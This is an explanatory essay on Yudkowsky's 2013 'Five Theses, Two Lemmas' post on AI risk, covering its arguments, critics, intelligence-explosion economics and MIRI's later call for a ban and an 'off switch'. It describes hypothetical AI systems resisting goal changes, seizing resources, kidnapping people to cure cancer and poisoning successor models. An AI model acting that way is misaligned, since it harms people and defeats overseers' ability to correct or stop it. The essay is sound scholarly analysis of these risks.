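# Yudkowsky's "Five Theses, Two Lemmas" (2013): the argument for AI risk and its critics

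## What the 2013 post says and how its parts fit together

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* is a short post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 5 May 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He condenses the institute's reasons for working on the safety of advanced AI into five factual claims, two intermediate conclusions (the "lemmas") and two recommendations. Most of the ideas were older, but the post is useful because it states them separately, so a reader can examine how they depend on one another.

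From 2000 to 2004 the institute consisted of Yudkowsky alone, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, and by 2006 most of its effort was going into outreach. It was then called the Singularity Institute. In January 2013 it announced its new name, MIRI, and a turn towards technical research (MIRI, 2013). *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published three weeks before the post, said the institute would now concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI with humane values that improves itself stably. One reason it gave for preferring mathematics was that strategic arguments about AI risk rest on assumptions that other researchers may not share. Its examples included value fragility and the orthogonality thesis, both of which are among the five theses.

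Yudkowsky opens the post with the worry that nobody knows how to build "a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences". This concerns him more than the possibility that bad people will build a self-improving AI before good people do. Good intentions are little help without that knowledge, so he treats research as the main task, ahead of stopping bad actors.

### Basic terms

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

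$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *P(o | a)* is the probability the agent assigns to action *a* leading to outcome *o*, and *U(o)* is that outcome's score. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of a system whose final goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing, so money would be an instrumental goal.

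The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent whose utility grows in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. Given two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. Such an agent could still be highly intelligent, since intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls this "efficient cross-domain optimization".

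### The theses, lemmas and implications

The five theses, in plain terms, are these:

- Intelligence explosion: a sufficiently smart AI can quickly make itself much smarter, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and can use each gain to get the next. It reaches a very high level before it runs out of quick improvements.
- Orthogonality: the space of possible minds contains agents with almost any set of preferences, and such agents can be powerful and competent in pursuing them. The paperclip maximizer is one.
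- Convergent instrumental goals: most final goals lead to some of the same instrumental goals. Someone who wants a galaxy of happy beings needs matter and energy, and so does a paperclip maximizer. An AI could therefore harm people without disliking them, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".
- Complexity of value: a description of what people want takes a great deal of information, even after they have examined their values and made them consistent (philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium). An AI with a randomly generated utility function would almost certainly do nothing that people find worthwhile.
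- Fragility of value: an AI whose goals are 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as nine correct digits out of ten do not reach nearly the right person by telephone. Some single omissions would remove almost all the value of the future.

Yudkowsky calls his first lemma indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that if programmers give a self-improving AI a list of things that seem good to them, the outcome will be bad, however good those things sound. An AI told to "make people happy" would turn people's pleasure centers up to the maximum. Programmers should instead give the AI a procedure for working out the right thing to do, such as modeling how people decide and then asking what they would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. If two projects succeeded at this but one had researchers who were 20% kinder, Yudkowsky would still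 hope for about equally good results from each.

The other lemma, "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", is that people can build a Friendly AI, but only with much more work than a merely self-improving AI requires. They must get the goals right and also make the rest of the system clean enough for those goals to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". An AI smart enough to modify itself cleanly would tend to do so anyway, but Yudkowsky worries that the explosion might begin sooner, with a cruder program that rewrites itself by genetic algorithms (random variation followed by selection) and preserves no goals.

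Yudkowsky draws two strategic implications from this. First, researchers should start work on indirect normativity and stable self-improvement immediately, because basic research is slow and nobody could yet describe how to do either, even with infinite computing power. Second, some project with very high standards needs an advantage over its sloppier rivals, since less careful projects will move faster by default. He suspects that the smartest researchers may contribute more to that advantage than giant supercomputers.

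### The four-thesis version

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page technical report, came out on 29 April 2013, six days before the post, according to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013). It examines how much a mind gains by reinvesting its abilities in improving itself. Yudkowsky included a digression on what AIs might want (section 1.3) because a reader who thinks a powerful AI is bound to kill everyone may find it hard to consider growth curves dispassionately.

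He lists four "major theses" in the report: intelligence explosion, orthogonality, complexity of value and instrumental convergence. The complexity thesis, as he states it there, rules out giving an AI a compressed principle such as "just make humans happy", but it does not cover an AI that has most human values and lacks one or two. The post covers that case with the fragility thesis, which the report's list omits.

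Yudkowsky words some claims more cautiously in the report than in the post. In the report, an AI "can potentially" grow quickly by human standards, while in the post a sufficiently smart AI "will be able to". But he also states a consequence that he leaves out of the post: the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI may largely settle the future of intelligent life from Earth, and plans that rely on people reacting in time and restraining it will probably fail. He concludes that the four theses together imply "a very large utility differential" between solving and not solving two design problems: how to build a self-improving AI with stable preferences that its makers can specify, and how to transfer human values to it. These problems are close to the subjects of the two lemmas.

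A utility differential is the difference in how good the outcomes are, not how probable they are. Neither text gives a probability of catastrophe or a date. In the report, Yudkowsky puts the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably cannot.

### How the lemmas depend on the theses

In mathematics, a lemma is a proven result that helps prove a larger one. Yudkowsky uses the word more loosely. He writes that the theses "seem to imply" the lemmas but does not derive them, so the reader has to reconstruct the steps.

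Yudkowsky describes indirect normativity as "how you deal with Complexity and Fragility". Any list of goals that programmers can write is much shorter than a full description of human values, so it leaves something out, and the omission may destroy nearly everything of value. This core argument also needs the other three theses. If a weak AI has badly chosen goals, its owners can switch it off. The intelligence explosion makes the AI strong enough to carry out its list to the end, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to take resources that people need. Orthogonality means that a clever AI would not necessarily see the list's faults and adopt better goals. These theses are reasons against using a list, but they do not show that a procedure for determining the goals would do better, so the constructive half of the lemma is a proposal.

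In its lemma on the extra difficulty of Friendliness, the MIRI post cites orthogonality by name to argue that people can build a Friendly AI because the space of minds contains one. This doesn't follow, since a design can exist in principle and still be beyond human engineers. Complexity and fragility explain why the goals are hard to get right, and the intelligence explosion explains why the AI would go through a long chain of self-modifications. The post also relies on convergence, without naming it, when it says that a smart enough AI will tend to modify itself cleanly. Most agents have an instrumental reason to keep their current goals, because letting them drift would make those goals harder to achieve. None of the theses sets an upper limit on the extra work, although the lemma's title includes the word "bounded".

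### Premises that the post leaves unstated

Even a full derivation would need at least three premises that Yudkowsky does not list.

Yudkowsky writes throughout about agents with preferences, utility functions and goal systems, so he assumes that advanced AI will pursue goals in that sense. Bales and colleagues point out that the orthogonality and convergence theses both depend on this assumption. They cite Joseph Carlsmith's argument that goals are useful for complex tasks, so designers will build them in or training will produce them. They also cite Eric Drexler, who argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) adds that "goal-directed" covers several different things. A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, whereas a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes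 might reliably tidy a house without ever looking for new ways to do it. Grace leaves open whether economic pressure favors the maximizer over the tidying machine.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the first self-improving system will decide the outcome, or nearly so. He states this in the report, and the second strategic implication depends on it, since a careful project needs to finish first only if finishing second is too late. Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, finds a similar assumption in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a sudden jump in capability lets a single system gain a decisive advantage and rules out solving the problem by trial and error. If progress is gradual, developers may be able to learn from a flawed early system. Adamczewski notes that Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano don't assume a sudden jump but still see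 misaligned AI as a danger, because human values might gradually lose influence. The post's argument that a careful project must finish first is harder to make without that jump.

The remaining premise is that ordinary development will not produce good goals by chance. Yudkowsky considers a utility function produced by a random process and one that programmers build from attractive ideas, but developers have other methods. Bales and colleagues take up the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain the goals of real systems. Orthogonality and convergence could then both be true but irrelevant to the systems people build.

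### Possible and likely

The third premise rests on a difference between claims about what is possible and predictions about what will happen. Orthogonality is a claim about existence. The later article *Orthogonality Thesis* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, puts it in the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", which doesn't predict what any researcher will want to build. Convergence is a claim about most utility functions, but it is still about possibilities. In the lemmas, Yudkowsky predicts that a list of good ideas "will lead to a bad outcome". To support that prediction, one needs to know which of the possible agents developers are likely to build. Even if bad goals outnumbered good ones a trillion to one, that ratio would be the probability of a bad AI only if developers picked goals at random.

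Readers have often confused the two. Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, separates the claim that unfriendly AI is possible from the claim that it is reasonably likely, and both from the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. When Cooper reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and a comment may have swayed the second poll, but the confusion is understandable because many people read "orthogonality" as "uncorrelated".

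The convergence thesis can also be mistaken for a stronger claim. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things as well.

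An existence claim such as orthogonality is enough to refute the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine must turn out benevolent, but it cannot show that the machine will probably turn out badly. Yudkowsky would not rest the case on possibility either. In a comment on the economics site Econlib in March 2016, he agreed that "only probabilities matter", while insisting that nobody had good knowledge of the year in which general AI would arrive. In the post, the complexity and fragility theses have to show that a bad outcome is probable, by showing that few of the goals a machine could have would lead to a good one. How much that matters depends on how well developers can give a machine the goals they intend.

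### Soares's restatement

In 2015 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restated the premises in *Four Background Claims*, which links to "Five Theses". He claims that humans have a general ability to solve problems across many domains, that AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans, that the decisions of such systems will shape the future, and that the systems will not be beneficial by default.

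The last claim keeps much of the older argument. Soares imagines an AI whose programmers told it to cure cancer. It might find that the shortest route involves kidnapping people for experiments, and it would resist attempts to change its goal, since a change would slow the cure. It would understand that nobody wanted this. Soares states explicitly that good goals will not arise by themselves. He defends this by saying that computers do exactly what people program them to do, so he still has hand-written goals in mind. Complexity and fragility are no longer separate premises, and neither is the intelligence explosion, since self-improvement appears only as one of several ways an AI might pull ahead. Unlike Yudkowsky, Soares also gives a rough date, expecting machine intelligence equal to a human's "likely within a century".

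The premise that humans have general intelligence is new. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the human mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, in which case there may be no general ability for engineers to reproduce. Soares replies that people readily master subjects that were foreign to their ancestors. He adds that whatever separates humans from chimpanzees evolved within a few million years, so engineers may be missing fairly few insights.

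Soares calls the claim that AI will shape the future "the most uncertain claim" of those he lists. He grants that an AI that collects stamps would at first earn money and buy them, because trading is worthwhile as long as other people hold the power. The claim depends on whether such a system could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage and stop needing to trade. Soares still expects the answer to be a clear yes.

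## Rapid self-improvement and keeping goals stable through it

Whether an AI could ever stop needing to trade with people depends largely on how much it gains by working on AI. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number for a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

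Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. Output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases at once, gave a k of 0.9946. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky sketches three futures to match:

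- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each step up in performance costs exponentially more computing, so a million AIs as clever as John von Neumann achieve little more than one would.
- With k just above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Robin Hanson. AI speeds up the whole economy until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single AI matters much.
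- With prompt k far above 1 there is an explosion. An AI rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, and it gets the benefit immediately, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He says in a footnote that he does not mean this as an argument by analogy. His evidence for the explosion comes mainly from human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could.

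The 2013 thesis is that an AI would get large returns from improving itself on a short timescale, and that it would reach very high capability before those returns ran out. One of these claims could be true without the other. For example, an AI might improve itself very quickly for a few months and then stall not far above the level of the best human researchers.

### The modern version

Economists now ask Yudkowsky's question with a standard model of research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

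$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If nothing is lost by working in parallel (λ = 1), that factor is 2^(1/r − 1).

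Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, the formula gives:

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.79 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Second doubling | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 14.8 months |
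| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 20 months | 45 months | 20 years |

This threshold differs slightly from Fermi's. A chain reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which corresponds to r = 1. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, while if r is below 1, software still improves but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The model cannot hold forever, because with r = 1.5 the doublings add up to infinite progress in about 22 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but they do not know how far away those limits are.

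### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first is that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. World population grew faster than exponentially for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026.

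Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry put in far more labor and capital. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

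He is probably right about that, but diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they push r below 1. His semiconductor example shows that research productivity can fall steeply while r stays well above 1. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, which gives an r of roughly 5. We can't infer r for AI software from this figure, because the research effort in it includes capital as well as labor, and a better chip does not do chip research.

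Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays as it is, the whole runs only ten times faster. Many parts of self-improvement could be the slow tenth, such as mining, building factories and generating power. He also points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These constraints affect hardware more than software, so self-improvement through software alone could avoid them for a while.

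Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He asked his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows steady exponential growth, and said nobody had.

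Thorstad can no longer say that performance on every plausible measure improves linearly. The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. According to Chan and colleagues, this length first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Computing power also grew fast over those years, so the trend does not show that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power.

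### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, but the other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

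Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is generous, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, reaching the same pace would take almost two years.

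Ho and Whitfill doubt their own estimates for several reasons. Papers on language models leave out ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. The model also comes from studies of whole economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on inputs that grow a thousandfold. Their most serious caveat is that if computing power for experiments stays fixed while AI labor grows, a standard correction divides every estimate by three, which brings them all below 1.

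Much depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when relative prices change. An intelligence explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1, because research labor can then replace computing. If it is below 1, the explosion fizzles out unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

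They tried two models and got opposite answers. In the first, research depends on the total computing power available, and the elasticity is 2.58, so labor substitutes for computing power easily. In the second, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity is then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms do not help in the second model, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for training the largest models by the same factor.

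It isn't obvious which model is right. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption especially weakens the pessimistic result, because it amounts to fixing the number of large experiments in advance. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find, which is evidence for the bottleneck.

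Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. In his model, AI must do a growing share of research tasks (capability) and do more research per unit of computing on the tasks it can already perform (efficiency). Neither makes up for the other, because a million mediocre researchers cannot do what one brilliant researcher does, and a brilliant system that is expensive to run cannot cover every task. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and finds an explosion in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the need for experiments, so the 49% is better read as the chance that AI labor would be enough for an explosion if experiments were not the bottleneck.

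### How much of the thesis this supports

AI already does part of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably close.

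This is good evidence for large returns on a short timescale, much better than anything available in 2013. There is far less evidence about how capable AI would become before the returns ran out. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the remaining room for efficiency gains at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, but this range is an input to its model rather than a measured result.

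Estimates of r also don't show that one project would pull decisively ahead, as the post's second strategic implication requires. They describe how fast AI research speeds up, and rivals might go through the same acceleration a few months later. Chan and colleagues consider both that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one and that the technology could spread quickly enough to keep power in check. They cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At ten times today's pace, though, four months would bring more than three years' worth of progress, so an ordinary commercial lead could become very large before competitors caught up.

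### Goals that survive self-modification

The lemma on the "large bounded extra difficulty" of Friendliness concerns what happens to an AI's goals during this growth. Yudkowsky's figure of a billion modifications makes the problem easy to quantify. If each change has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the goals, the probability that they survive *n* changes is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

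If an AI changes itself a billion times, and each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of an error that corrupts its goals, the probability that the goals survive is 37%. Raising that to 99% requires an error rate of about one in a hundred billion. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, so Yudkowsky wanted a design in which errors do not accumulate. The AI could use probabilities to reason about the world, but it would approve changes to itself by something closer to mathematical proof.

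MIRI worried that an intelligence explosion might start with an AI too crude to keep its goals stable. This could happen if improving AI software takes less ability than improving it while preserving its goals. A project that insists on stable goals would then have to build a more capable AI before it could safely begin, and a less careful rival could start sooner.

Chan and colleagues describe a different process, in which AI systems help to train their successors and goals have to pass from one generation to the next. There may be only dozens of generations, which would leave fewer chances for errors to accumulate. But training a new model replaces the whole system at once, and developers have no proof that the goals carry over. Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system that did most of the research could "poison" its successors.

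### The conversation of October 2013

Five months after the post, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated these ideas with three skeptics: Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysics postdoc who now runs Anthropic. MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript in 2014.

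Steinhardt was not convinced that developers must build safety in from the start. He thought that the more technical safety work people do, the later in development they can add safety. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained, for example, a vision system that nobody designed with safety in mind and nobody fully understands.

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He was happy to put such a vision system into a Friendly AI, because it only forms beliefs about the world. He wanted rigor in the parts that choose actions and, above all, in the parts that modify the system, where an error can "twist the future purpose" of everything that follows. He said that a safe architecture has places where engineers can use whatever works, but that nobody can add a safe architecture to a finished system built that way. He expected 10% of the job to be getting the goals right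 and 90% to be getting the rest of the AI right so that the goals kept working as it improved itself.

Steinhardt replied that a system so easily thrown off course would fail long before it became dangerous, and Amodei suggested that being safe and working at all might go together. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. An AI that thinks things fall upward soon breaks down, but if an error changes a tenth of its goals, nothing that happens in the world will show it that something is wrong. This is probably his best argument in the conversation, because it explains why ordinary debugging might fix an AI's competence and leave its goals broken.

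Yudkowsky also admitted a gap in his list of theses. Ten thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next one only if the conditions stay the same, and becoming superintelligent changes them. He thought this probably called for another thesis, which he named "the context change thesis". His example was an AI that makes people happy while pleasing them is its only way to produce smiles, but covers the world in smiley faces once it has the power. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Yudkowsky insisted that the AI had always understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI.

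Neither side foresaw what happened next very well. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt thought that AI below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI, which is hard to maintain now that such AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt corrected him, and the field went on to build its most powerful systems out of them. Yudkowsky did say that researchers first look for algorithms that work and only then try to understand them, which describes the following decade fairly well. He also said he would be much more hopeful if AI disasters grew gradually in size, but he did not expect them to. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggest that there may be some smaller warnings after all.

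### From a head start to a ban

In 2013 Yudkowsky planned for a careful project to finish first. He had little hope of handing safety results to another team that was about to build a dangerous AI, because that team would have needed to work with much greater concern from the start. The careful project did not have to be MIRI's own, but somebody had to make sure it was ahead. Karnofsky preferred to leave many of the hard problems until more advanced AI could help with them, but Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left by then.

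MIRI turned toward policy and public outreach in 2024, and it no longer recommends that the right people race to build superintelligence first. MIRI's *The Problem* (February 2025) calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

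MIRI changed its position because it now thinks safety requires more extra work. A head start helps only if it is longer than the additional time a careful project needs. MIRI now says this work could easily take several generations of researchers, and no company's lead will last that long. It does not think a well-funded crash program would solve the problem either, because many people would have reasons to exaggerate their own proposals, and whoever ran the program would have to pick out from among them the few experts who can recognize a fatal flaw. The extra difficulty may still be bounded, as Yudkowsky claimed in the lemma, but the bound is too high for the 2013 plan to work.

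MIRI's first priority is therefore an "off switch". Governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes the off switch will win support from people who reject a full ban, since it would also help with smaller accidents. Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways of pausing automated AI research, though they don't call for a general ban. They warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favored one.

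## Whether an AI could have any goal, and whether it would seek power

An off switch is worth building only if a very capable AI might do something people would want to stop. Yudkowsky argues in his orthogonality thesis that high intelligence would not prevent such an AI from having bad goals.

His main argument describes how to build a paperclip maximizer. How many paperclips an action would produce is a question of fact, and an AI with a good model of the world can answer it, just as it could work out how many lives a vaccine would save. An engineer then connects the answers to the machine's controls so that it always takes the action with the highest count. The machine doesn't have to believe that paperclips are good, because no part of the design deals with what is good.

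On Arbital, Yudkowsky later separated a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because building it is no harder than the goal itself makes it. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to make paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well. The thesis does not cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

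Yudkowsky uses a story about Gandhi to answer the objection that an intelligent agent might think about its goal and drop it. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered. If someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he refuses it because he can foresee the murders and judges them by his current values. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become kind because a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips.

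This shows that an agent would not choose to change its goals, but error or further training could still change them. Yudkowsky also reports that Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. Those might not include goals that are good for people, so the thesis could be false in a way that makes the problem worse.

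### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that an AI would escape human control depends on general intelligence, meaning the ability to do everything people can do and more. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. But people can also reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was pointless, and Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

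Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that an AI would be able to question its own goal. A paperclip maximizer could ask whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. But it needs a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should almost always keep its current goal. In one exception he describes, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximizer unless it adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer accepts because this results in more paperclips.

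Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if three contested claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even if they are, people may not be safe, because if the true morality is to maximize pleasure, the AI would have a reason to replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

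The claim that moral knowledge brings motivation is the weakest of the three. Philosophers call it moral internalism, and Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that it offers no protection even if it is true. He imagines a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no urge to follow any of it. Strong internalists would say that such a person could exist but would not be making genuine moral judgments. Likewise, their view does not rule out an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone. It implies only that the AI had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

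Dung also cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If those opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to accept internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%, but an argument from realism also needs the motivational claim. The essay adds a wager: if realism is false, nothing matters, so human extinction would not be bad. This wager has no bearing on what an AI would want.

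Peter Railton makes the more modest claim that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely linked to learning to respond to evidence, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. Dung replies that a mind can have moral skill without being motivated to act morally. This reply is enough to defend orthogonality as a claim about possible minds, but Railton could still be right about the minds that training usually produces.

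### Whether beliefs and values come apart

In *The obliqueness thesis*, Jessica Taylor objects to picturing a mind as a set of beliefs with a separate goal attached. She takes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis to imply that an agent's program is roughly as long as the part that makes it intelligent plus the part that specifies its goal. But some values need a particular kind of mind. For example, an animal that cannot do mathematics will not value elegant proofs as mathematicians do.

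Learning can also disrupt a goal. If an agent defines its goal in terms of one theory of the world, it has to translate the goal when it finds a better theory. Taylor compares this to correcting a floor plan that connects the wrong rooms. Adding detail will not fix the plan, so something has to change, and logic alone does not determine how.

Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, also rejects the opposite view that all intelligent agents end up with the same goals. Her objection weakens the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't show that intelligence would make AI safe. She thinks it is impossible to give a superintelligence the values people have now.

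*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) extends this argument to competition between agents. It accepts that paperclip maximizers are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality, but predicts that maximizers would lose to agents that value intelligence for its own sake. It argues that a maximizer has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics and defend an arbitrary goal against more useful ones. Yudkowsky had already pointed out on Arbital that a maximizer can do science "for now" because science leads to more paperclips. The 2026 post replies that this does not show that the motive would survive long competition.

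Nobody has measured how much extra work that translation takes, but it seems like little for a machine that can rewrite physics. Competition also stops mattering if one AI gains a decisive lead and suppresses its rivals, which the post's author calls "the real crux". If the author is right, the winner would still have no particular reason to care about people.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that orthogonality does not apply to language models because they learned their knowledge and their values from the same human writing. He thinks any intelligence without a rich set of values would be overwhelmed by possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games, so nobody can check them all. People cope because their values direct them to what is relevant. In his view, an AI that tried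 to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust and sunspots, and would never finish planning.

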